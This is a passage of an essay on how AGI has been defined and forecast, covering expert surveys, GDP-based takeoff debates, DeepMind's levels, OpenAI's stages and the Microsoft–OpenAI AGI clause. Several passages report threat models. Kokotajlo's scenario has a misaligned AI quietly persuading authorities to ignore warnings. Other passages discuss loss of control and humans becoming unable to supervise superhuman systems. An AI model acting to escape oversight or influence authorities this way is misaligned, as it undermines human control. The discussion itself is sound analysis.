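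How the questions were asked may also have mattered. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when machines would take over the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought machines would take over late. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Small changes of format have large effects in these surveys. In 2023, people who named a year for a given probability put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

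The 2016 forecasts about AI researchers suggest that the gap between predictions for tasks and for jobs is more an inconsistency brought out by the framing of the questions than a considered estimate of diffusion. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, but to be able to do an AI researcher's job only in 109. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and about 124. Neither physical labour nor slow adoption explains this well, because AI researchers work mostly at a computer and AI companies would be unlikely to wait decades to automate their work. People may simply give later dates when they picture a particular job in detail, especially their own. In 2023, too, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as among the last to be automated. Some respondents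 may well still have had diffusion in mind.

Researchers also seem to pay little attention to differences in wording that should matter. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports a 2019 survey about when machines will be able to do "every or almost every task" that people can. That should be easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the standard in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but researchers forecast 2060, almost the same date as in those surveys.

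Newer surveys define AGI more exactly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defines AGI as a commercially available system that can do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do them better than a professional at the 90th percentile in 2025, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do agree, the median date was 2050. This is later than the 2023 survey's median of 2047, even though the new definition leaves out physical work. Part of the reason may be that the new question also requires a majority of the panel to recognise the system as AGI.

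The same experts expected large effects on society at least as soon as AGI. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. They gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, assuming the panel agrees at some point before 2100. The two figures come from different kinds of average, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Karnofsky's view that AI could transform society without being AGI. All these dates may be too late. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, but a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

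### Growth as a yardstick

Economic growth may be a better measure than anyone's opinion because it combines AI's uneven abilities into one figure, using the prices people pay. Developers also can't train a model directly to raise growth, as they can to raise benchmark scores. In 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed growth of 10% a year as a test, which METR's *AGI* lists among definitions based on economic effects.

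Economic growth was already a common measure in debates about "takeoff", which AI Impacts describes as AI going from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. In a fast takeoff, annual growth could jump from around 3% to more than 100% without a long period at rates in between.

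Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a weaker version of a technology is usually easier to build, and he thought a weaker AGI would have nearly as large an effect as the full version. He expected an AI that could make the economy grow by perhaps 50% a year to arrive before one that could make it grow by 100%, probably years earlier. He also regarded output as a good indicator of other effects, including military power. If he is right, people will see the warning in economic growth while there is still time to act on it.

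Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that a warning from gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, might come too late. Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, cared more about what he called the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He thought this would probably happen over an extended period rather than on a single day, so its boundary is vague too.

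He begins by observing that faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of AI's abilities, and that each would come some time after the abilities it requires. Those abilities and delays may differ, so anyone who uses growth to estimate when the point of no return will come has to show that the two are closely linked.

Kokotajlo then gave reasons the loss of control might come first. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace most workers, but it could still be worth having as an adviser to a political faction. Speeding up the world economy means designing products, building factories and competing with established firms, which could take years, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival states might also keep their best AI for themselves, so its work would never appear in the market. And an AI with harmful aims might only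 have to persuade the authorities to keep ignoring the people who warn about it, without openly seizing power.

Kokotajlo found a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on roughly the same path as in antiquity. Growth did not noticeably take off until around 1850. In the online discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader objected that growth was already picking up by 1700 and that figures for individual countries show this better. Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, but thought that most of his points still held. He had already warned against relying heavily on the analogy, and he also allowed that growth might speed up before the point of no return.

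Christiano was not persuaded. According to a note Kokotajlo added later, Christiano expected companies to develop AI products much faster than they had developed earlier ones. They could then put a new system to use, and speed up the economy, in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) took up the same disagreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, expected output to stay on its usual trend until the world ended abruptly. He argued that regulation keeps many advances from having much effect. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, for example, makes little difference when approval and production take most of the time. He also rejected the idea that an almost complete AGI would have almost the full effect, pointing out that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain design as humans but far less than a tenth of their impact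 on the world. Christiano replied that evolution did not select for usefulness, whereas AI developers do, so he expected usefulness to rise more steadily.

Much of the dispute depends on whether companies can put a new system to use before developers build a much better one. If they can, each stage of progress will show up in GDP growth. But if adoption takes years and the next big advance takes only months, GDP will reflect the effects of systems that developers replaced long ago.

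Growth may respond weakly as well as late. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), 69 economists considered a scenario for 2030 in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all household and factory work. Their median forecast under that scenario was annual growth of 3.5% in the American economy by 2050, compared with 2.5% in their general forecast. They were very uncertain, with a typical range of 1% to 7%, but even 7% is far below Christiano's 19%. Some pointed to the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity, and others to shortages of energy and chips. If they are right, AI could meet most definitions of AGI without producing even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense.

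A measure can use economic weights without waiting for growth. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson measures progress by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily do, weighted by their economic value in 2022. His main measure of takeoff speed is the time AI takes to go from 20% of those tasks to all of them. Fixing the year stops the weights from shifting as AI makes work cheaper, and slow adoption doesn't lower the score. But someone has to judge whether an AI could readily do a task that no employer has yet given it.

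## 2023 and 2024: language models prompt a move from one line to levels

Before 2022, few people had reason to ask whether an existing system was AGI, because Deep Blue and its successors were plainly narrow. The question became harder to answer after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 could discuss medicine, write programs and answer legal questions, although nobody had built it specifically for any of these tasks. It also invented facts and got simple sums wrong. People could reasonably call it general if they cared most about breadth, but not if they wanted the reliability of a competent adult.

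### "Sparks of AGI"

Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, had early access to GPT-4. In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which argued that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

The researchers started from a 1994 definition of intelligence that covers reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. They then invented tasks to test these abilities, since any published benchmark might have been in GPT-4's training data. A New York Times report, reprinted in the Khaleej Times, describes several of these tasks. The researchers asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs in three rows on the book and laying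 the laptop on top of them. They asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. They also had GPT-4 write code that drew a unicorn, deleted the lines that drew the horn, and asked it to put the horn back. It did so, which suggests it could connect the code with the parts of the animal.

Bubeck and his colleagues also reported failures. GPT-4 often got arithmetic problems such as 116 × 114 + 178 × 157 wrong when it answered immediately, but when they told it to write out the steps, it was right about 90% of the time with numbers up to 200. They thought this showed a weakness in planning ahead, and that a complete AGI might need more than next-word prediction.

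Critics mainly attacked the method. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the New York Times that big companies were "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". He noted that the paper's introduction called its approach subjective and informal. Outside researchers could not repeat the tests, because Microsoft had used a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to avoid hate speech and misinformation. Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist quoted in the University of Illinois' *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), thought the paper made some interesting observations but also "really over-the-top claims" that could lead people to trust flawed systems.

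The tasks also had weaknesses. Many textbooks prove that there are infinitely many primes, so a rhyming proof is better evidence of skill with language than with mathematics. A collection of impressive answers also doesn't show how often a model produces them.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that people largely agreed about what GPT-4 had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. This is mostly right, although the agreement can't have been very secure when only two companies could run the model. Better tests would have shown how often GPT-4 succeeded, but not how often it had to succeed to count as general.

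### The claim that AGI had already arrived

In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that ChatGPT and similar models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but unlike its predecessors, it let users program it for many kinds of calculation. They thought a model could likewise be the first AGI because it is general, even if its successors are better at everything.

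Agüera y Arcas and Norvig listed five kinds of generality in language models. The models covered any topic that people had written about online, did many kinds of task, handled images and sometimes sound as well as text, and worked in dozens of languages. They could also take up a new task from instructions. The argument depends most on this last ability, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig saw as a real break between narrow and general systems. The makers of a narrow system decide in advance what it will do, but a user can make up the word "equiantonyms" for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, explain it in one sentence and ask a language model for examples.

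This is slightly at odds with their call, in the same essay, for a scorecard instead of a yes-or-no answer. The two are consistent if a system crosses a line when it becomes general and then improves by degrees. They were sceptical of other sudden jumps, and cited work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo on how a scoring rule can make gradual progress look like one. Suppose a model is equally likely to get each digit of a five-digit answer right, and its errors are independent. If its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 33% and then to 77%. A test that gives marks only for fully correct answers would make the ability seem to appear suddenly, whereas partial credit would show steady improvement.

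The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), arguing that the essay had lowered the standard for AGI. Marcus had earlier defined AGI as flexible and general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". The models of 2023 could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess, and they made things up when writing biographies. According to Marcus and Davis, even Shane Legg, who was more optimistic about AI than they were, agreed that the essay had lowered the standard.

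They also argued that nobody can know which parts of AGI are most important until somebody has built all of it, and that unexpected versatility is not intelligence. Graphics chips were designed for video games and turned out to be good for training neural networks and mining cryptocurrency, but that does not make them AGI.

The comparison with chips is weak, because people had to write new software for each use, while a language model can attempt a new task from a description. The objection about reliability is much stronger, because a model that attempts any task but often fails can do fewer tasks well than it attempts. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had admitted that the models had many flaws, and replied that fixing every flaw would require superintelligence. But Marcus and Davis asked only for roughly human reliability. The two sides disagreed partly about the facts, since the essay described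 the models as competent at "pretty much any information task" that people can do in words. They also disagreed about how well a system must do a task for the task to count towards its generality.

### Google DeepMind's levels

In November 2023 Morris and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind that included Legg, proposed a scale with room for both positions. They reviewed nine definitions, from Turing's test to the claim that AGI was already here, and drew six principles from them:

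1. Judge a system by its capabilities and not by its internal processes. It doesn't have to think as people do or be conscious.
2. Require both generality and performance.
3. Test cognitive and "metacognitive" tasks, but do not require physical ones. Metacognitive abilities include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help.
4. Judge potential and not deployment.
5. Choose tasks with "ecological validity", meaning tasks like the ones people value in real life, even if a computer cannot easily mark the results.
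6. Describe the path to AGI and not a single endpoint. The model was the set of levels that the car industry uses for automated driving, which lets people discuss partly automated cars clearly.

The levels form a grid, with rows that grade performance and two columns that separate narrow from general systems. The examples in the grid date from 2023, and Morris and colleagues described their placement as approximate.

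| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculators, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None yet |
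| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all people | The protein-structure program AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. A system's written English, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The 50th percentile is therefore a higher standard than it may seem, since most adults cannot do most skilled jobs at all. On performance alone, a calculator would be superhuman and narrow, but it is at level 0 because it isn't AI. That is a fact about how it works, which the first principle was supposed to exclude.

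A system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks. ChatGPT and its rivals were already Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays, but only Emerging at most others, so they were rated Emerging overall. Morris and colleagues wanted developers to publish each model's levels on different tasks when they released it.

Older definitions also fit on the scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were describing Emerging AGI, Legg's own definition corresponds roughly to Competent AGI, and the one in OpenAI's Charter is closer to Exceptional AGI. People who had been arguing about whether AGI existed could now agree that Emerging AGI did and Competent AGI did not, but only if they accepted the labels. Somebody who thinks ChatGPT had no general intelligence would object to calling it any kind of AGI.

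Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that a 2025 update of the levels still rated the best systems as Emerging. In early 2026, Todd rated models as expert at coding tasks that take several hours, but worse than almost everyone at managing projects that last more than a couple of days.

### A separate scale for autonomy

OpenAI's Charter makes high autonomy part of the definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale from ability, because a system's abilities affect how much people can safely delegate to it but do not determine how much they choose to delegate.

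| Level of autonomy | Division of work | Example | What makes it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | Nothing |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates minor parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when asked | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals | Training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
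| 4: Expert | AI leads and a person gives guidance | Making scientific discoveries | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI works fully autonomously | An autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

A teacher may have good reason to keep a class at autonomy level 0 however capable the AI is. Risks also depend on both capability and autonomy. A superhuman system that only answers questions poses different dangers from the same system running a company. Morris and colleagues associated level 4 autonomy with mass job loss, and level 5 with misaligned AI and concentration of power.

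The last column contains predictions, but developers built agents without waiting for Exceptional AGI. The models that completed hours of coding in early 2026 still counted as Emerging overall. Morris and colleagues had allowed for something like this, since a general system can be strong enough at particular tasks to justify more autonomy on them than its overall rating would.

### Potential and deployment

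The principle of judging potential keeps legal and social obstacles out of the rating, which is the clearest argument against making diffusion part of the definition of AGI. Suppose one country allows AI to practise medicine and its neighbour forbids it. If the definition required AI to have taken over doctors' work, the same system could be AGI in one country but not the other, because the definition would depend on how each economy used the system rather than on what the system could do.

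Safety is another reason not to make the rating depend on release. Morris and colleagues leaned towards including dangerous abilities, such as deception and advanced biochemistry, in a test for AGI. Developers can test for these in a closed environment, but if the rating required release, nobody could establish that a system was AGI until somebody had taken the risk of releasing it.

The main difficulty is that a system's potential depends on conditions that somebody has to choose. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw, although it sometimes gave hands the wrong number of fingers. But most users found it hard to write good instructions for it, and skilled users were selling theirs, so the system might have been only Competent when ordinary users wrote the instructions. Morris and colleagues concluded that tests should approximate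 performance in real use rather than under ideal conditions.

This concession is reasonable and doesn't give up the principle, though it does mean that evidence from use matters. A trial with a few hundred ordinary users can show whether a system works for them before an industry adopts it. A hospital might reject a system because it makes too many mistakes, which is evidence about its ability, or because of liability law, which isn't. Adoption figures combine the two cases, so they are poor evidence of capability even when they are good evidence of impact.

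In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), Morris, Altman and colleagues later accepted "deployed impacts" as one of three ways to describe what a model can do, and thought policymakers might find it especially valuable. They warned that deployed impacts will always lag behind and will shift as the economy changes. Other researchers have since argued that deployment belongs in the definition.

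### How many tasks are "most tasks"?

In Scientific American, Morris called the levels a "very practical, empirical definition". But the original paper didn't settle which tasks to test or what share of them a system must pass, and it gives different standards for passing. In one place, it says a system earns a level by passing "the majority" of the tests, but a little later it says the required share will probably be "a very high percentage". Elsewhere, it says a system has not reached a level if it can't do some tasks that people typically can.

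The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose system A performs at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on 60% of tasks and at the 30th percentile on the other 40%, while system B performs at the 55th percentile on all of them. Assume also that someone at the 30th percentile of skilled adults does at least as well as an unskilled person.

| Rule for the overall level | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
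| The level it reaches on more than half of tasks | Expert AGI | Competent AGI |
| The level it reaches on at least 90% of tasks | Emerging AGI | Competent AGI |
| The level of its average percentile | Competent AGI | Competent AGI |

Under the majority rule, A is Expert because 60% of its results are above the 90th percentile. Under the 90% rule, it is below Competent because it reaches the 50th percentile on only 60% of tasks. Changing the rule lowers A by two levels, although its abilities stay the same. Its average percentile is 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 30 = 69, which would make it Competent, although it doesn't perform at the Competent level on any task.

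The choice of rule also affects which system counts as more advanced, since A is ahead of B on the majority rule and behind it on the 90% rule. Moving from one system to the next can therefore count as progress under one rule and decline under the other. Changing the list of tasks can also change a system's level. If there are 100 tasks and each of A's 40 weak ones is split in two, A is strong on only 60 out of 140, or 43%, and drops to Emerging even on the majority rule.

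Real models have had profiles like A's. Morris and colleagues' paper on jaggedness compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on two benchmarks. The model scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average for human experts on a mathematics competition, roughly in the top 3%. On a set of visual puzzles, it scored 1.02 standard deviations below the human average, roughly in the bottom 16%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above average on both. Two benchmarks are far too few to rate a model, but they show that the gap can narrow from one generation to the next. If it keeps narrowing, the choice of rule will matter less.

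Until then, the levels replace one disputed line with several. Each line still has a date when some system first crosses it, and people can still dispute whether a particular system has done so. Suppose A slowly improves on its weak tasks from the 30th percentile to the 49th. Under the 90% rule, its level doesn't change until it gains one more point and becomes Competent. The Competent line also keeps much of the old line's significance, since Morris and colleagues thought that Competent AGI best matched most earlier ideas of AGI and might bring rapid social change.

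The levels still have an advantage over a single line, since a dispute over whether a system is "Emerging" or "Competent" is narrower than one over whether it is AGI. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* distinguishes five levels of generality, with AlphaGo at level 1, a Waymo self-driving car at level 2 and the ChatGPT of 2022 at level 3. But level 4 requires success in "the majority" of human cognitive domains, which again raises the question of how to count them. Google DeepMind later treated the 2023 levels as a first step, and in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposed a profile of separate abilities instead of a single rating.

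### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a scale of its own at a company meeting. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the wording of an internal document that Bloomberg had reproduced:

| Stage | Description |
|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | AI with conversational language |
| 2: Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving |
| 3: Agents | Systems that can take actions |
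| 4: Innovators | AI that can aid in invention |
| 5: Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization |

According to a Bloomberg report reprinted by TechCentral, reasoners would solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no access to tools, and agents could spend several days acting for a user. The report also says that OpenAI's leaders told employees the company was at stage 1 and close to stage 2. Executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the scale, which they considered a work in progress.

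The scale doesn't use percentiles. Its stages are different kinds of activity, so a system need not reach them in order. A program such as AlphaFold can aid invention without being able to hold a conversation or act on someone's behalf. The stages are also loosely described. Axios describes stage 4 as AI that can "aid in invention", while Bloomberg describes it as AI that can come up with innovations. A good search engine might meet Axios's description, but most people would find it hard to meet Bloomberg's.

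AGI is not one of the stages. Goldman (2024) asked in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* whether AGI would arrive at stage 4, stage 5 or a later stage not on the list, and where superintelligence belonged. Most definitions of AGI would place it before stage 5, because stage 5 requires doing the work of a whole organisation, which no individual can do. Under the Charter's definition, AGI might fall anywhere from stage 3 onwards, depending on how much paid work the agents could do and how well.

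Leaving AGI off the scale may simply have avoided an unproductive argument. Goldman suspected that the vagueness was also useful to OpenAI. Under the company's rules at the time, its board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences did not cover any system the board classed as AGI. The five stages did not commit the board to declaring AGI at any particular stage.

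## 2019 to April 2026: OpenAI gives up the idea of an AGI moment, and a contract gives up the word

OpenAI's five-stage scale of 2024 had no stage called AGI, although The Decoder matched the Charter's definition to the last stage. Five years earlier, OpenAI had described AGI as very different from the systems before it. In the announcement of Microsoft's first investment (OpenAI, 2019), co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that building an AI system still took a lot of manual engineering for each well-defined task. An AGI would be able to master a field as well as the world's leading experts, and more fields than any one person. He imagined a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. Nobody has ever had all of those skills, so this AGI would be well above human level from the start.

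Brockman also described OpenAI's work as "a sequence of increasingly powerful AI technologies", so the company already had some idea of gradual progress. But its deal with Microsoft divided that sequence into "pre-AGI technologies", some of which OpenAI would license, and AGI, which it would keep. OpenAI later stopped believing in a sharp break between the two, and then gave up the contract terms that depended on one.

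### From a moment to a series

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AGI no longer seemed like "a moment in time". OpenAI explained the change in 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It had once expected a "discontinuous moment" when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now regarded the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems", each more useful than the last.

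This wording still assumes that some system will be the first AGI, but OpenAI no longer expected that system to differ greatly from the one before it.

OpenAI concluded that when progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AGI were going to arrive suddenly, developers could only practise for it by treating today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI did this in 2019 when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. If progress is gradual, each system provides evidence about the next one. OpenAI therefore releases its models, studies how people use and misuse them, and applies the lessons to their successors, a policy it calls iterative deployment. It also expects regular releases to give society time to adapt. OpenAI used the same distinction to explain why researchers had reacted so differently to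 ChatGPT. Those who expected a sudden AGI tended to see its release as a setback for safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn.

The policy works only if lessons from one system hold for the next, people have time to apply them, and any mistakes are small enough to recover from. OpenAI acknowledged that what it learns from earlier models is "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also expected that some future models might be too risky for general release. It might then limit them to trusted users or restricted environments, or release only tools and technologies that the AI had developed. But each of these precautions reduces what OpenAI can learn from ordinary use, so the policy would provide the least evidence about the most dangerous systems.

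### Smooth progress can be fast

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”*, written by one researcher and not on behalf of the institute, objects that OpenAI never explained what it meant by "continuous". Forecasters usually call progress continuous if each new result fits the earlier trend. Such progress is predictable but can be very fast. Many people instead take the word to mean slow and gradual, and the researcher suspected that OpenAI was relying on this meaning when it treated a continuous world as easier to manage.

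If some measure of AI ability doubled every four months for three years, it would double nine times and rise 512-fold, but it would grow by the same 19% every month, with no sudden jump. The table compares this with a measure that doubles every two years.

| Time since the start | Doubling every four months | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 8 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 64 | 2 |
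| 3 years | 512 | 2.8 |

Progress is continuous in both columns, and both would be straight lines on a graph that gives every doubling the same height. But in the faster case, the measure rises by 256 in the last four months, slightly more than in all the previous months together. If it measured the length of task a system can finish, a system that began with one-hour tasks would end with 512-hour tasks, about 13 weeks of full-time work. Someone who looked only at the first year would have seen it go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working day.

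The example also shows that frequent releases can bring one of the benefits OpenAI expects from them without the other. Engineers can learn more from a model if its successor is similar, and a company could keep the steps small even in the faster case by releasing a new model every month, each only 19% ahead of the last. But governments, schools and employers need calendar time to adapt, and more frequent releases don't give them any. If a parliament takes a year to pass a law in response to one model, the best model will be eight times as advanced on this measure by then. With a doubling every two years, it would be only 1.4 times as advanced.

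MIRI's reply also accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for describing a gradual transition while expecting the world after AGI to be "more different from today's world than today's is from the 1500s". The MIRI researcher took this to mean that centuries of change would fit into a few years. But OpenAI wrote only that the transformation would start within a few years, and gave no date for its end. A gradual transition is consistent with a change that large if the change takes decades. OpenAI's argument that society will have time to adapt depends on how long the change takes, so the lack of an estimate is a serious omission.

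Smooth progress can also cross an important threshold. The MIRI reply points out that in 2023 OpenAI itself announced that its methods for aligning AI, meaning getting it to act as people intend, would not scale to superintelligence. Those methods relied on human supervision, and OpenAI expected that people would be unable to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Even if AI's ability rises without any jump, at some point people will no longer be able to check its work, and lessons from before that point may not apply after it.

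OpenAI hoped that more capable AI would help solve this problem, though it acknowledged this was "not yet proven". The MIRI researcher replied that developers who bring AI closer to being able to solve alignment also bring it closer to being able to cause a catastrophe, and that nobody knows which ability will come first or how far apart the two will be. The researcher wanted companies to stop racing to build superintelligence and to show that it would be safe before building it.

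The reply makes a good case that steady progress is not enough to make learning from releases safe. It offers much less evidence about how fast progress will be or how close together the two abilities are. OpenAI's policy could work well if progress is slow enough and the dangerous ability is far enough away. So the disagreement is mostly about speed and thresholds, and OpenAI's move to a gradual view of AGI did little to settle either.

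### What other companies call their goal

OpenAI's main rivals differ in how much they use the term AGI. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues, quotes Anthropic's mission statement, which was to "ensure transformative AI helps people and society". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that he disliked the term "AGI" because it was imprecise and had attracted too much science fiction and hype, so he used "powerful AI" instead.

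Amodei's description of powerful AI, which he summed up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", is more detailed than most definitions of AGI. The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and mathematics. It can do anything a remote worker can do on a computer, and it can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

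The last part of Amodei's description depends on hardware as well as ability. The same model would meet it with a large data centre but not with a single rack of chips, though it would have the same rating on Morris and colleagues' levels in both cases. Amodei was interested in what AI could do for medicine and the economy, where the number of copies matters a great deal. But his definition still has a threshold, and he thought AI could pass it as early as 2026 or take much longer.

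Google DeepMind's leaders have kept the term AGI. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, described AGI in interviews in 2025 as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. He uses the human brain as his benchmark because it is the only known example of general intelligence. One of his suggested tests is whether a system that knew only what physicists knew in the early twentieth century could devise general relativity, as Einstein did. A system that could do most office jobs but never have an original scientific idea would not count as AGI by this standard.

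Shane Legg, who helped to name AGI, sets a lower first threshold. In a Google DeepMind podcast in December 2025, he defined "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do, and gave it an even chance of arriving by 2028. "Full AGI" comes later, when a system can do everything human minds can, including the work of exceptional scientists and artists, and superintelligence lies beyond that. Legg treats AGI as a direction of progress with named milestones along it. Hassabis's definition is closer to Legg's full AGI, so the two could agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

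Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, committed the company to building general intelligence in January 2024. He told The Verge that he had no one-sentence definition and that breadth was the important part. In July 2025 he published a letter about a different goal, "personal superintelligence", which would help people pursue their own aims. He gave no test for that term either. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, rejected the term "AGI", arguing that human intelligence is itself specialised, so people should not call human-level AI general.

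These definitions make the companies' forecasts hard to compare. Amodei's system would be far more capable than Legg's minimal AGI, yet his earliest date comes before the year for which Legg gave even odds. This is partly because Amodei gave the earliest date he thought plausible, while Legg gave a date he thought had an even chance of being right. They probably also disagree about how fast AI will improve, and would still disagree if they used the same word.

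### A contract that depended on AGI

Companies can leave a term vague in an essay or an interview, but a contract that makes payments depend on a milestone has to be more exact. A large drug company, for example, may agree to pay a small one when a regulator approves a new medicine. This usually works because the regulator is independent of both companies, judges known kinds of evidence from trials, and gets none of the payment. The AGI clause in the contracts between Microsoft and OpenAI never had all of these features.

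OpenAI began as a nonprofit but needed far more money than donors were likely to give. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm and made a deal in which Microsoft provided $1 billion and computing infrastructure in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology, as The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* recounts. According to Fortune (2019), Microsoft would be OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Brockman told the magazine that this did not conflict with OpenAI's principles, because the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology, and licensing would pay for its work on AGI. Because the deal excluded AGI, OpenAI could take Microsoft's money without promising it the technology that was supposed to benefit everyone.

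The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. The news item *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* reports that the 36-page agreement defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter. Unless another part of the contract was more specific, valuable rights depended on a phrase that experts could interpret in several ways.

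The contract relied on OpenAI's board to decide whether a system was AGI. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's explanation of its structure: "The board determines when we've attained AGI." If the board found that a system was AGI, OpenAI could withhold it from Microsoft, its biggest outside investor. Microsoft had some protection against an opportunistic decision, because the board had a duty to the nonprofit's mission and OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computing power. But Microsoft still had to trust the other party to decide a question in which that party had a large interest.

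### The $100 billion test

In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a financial condition to their definition of AGI. OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive profits only up to a fixed maximum. The Information reported in December 2024 that AGI would exist under the agreement only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to those investors, about $100 billion (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, a system also still had to meet the earlier definition by outperforming people at most commercially valuable work.

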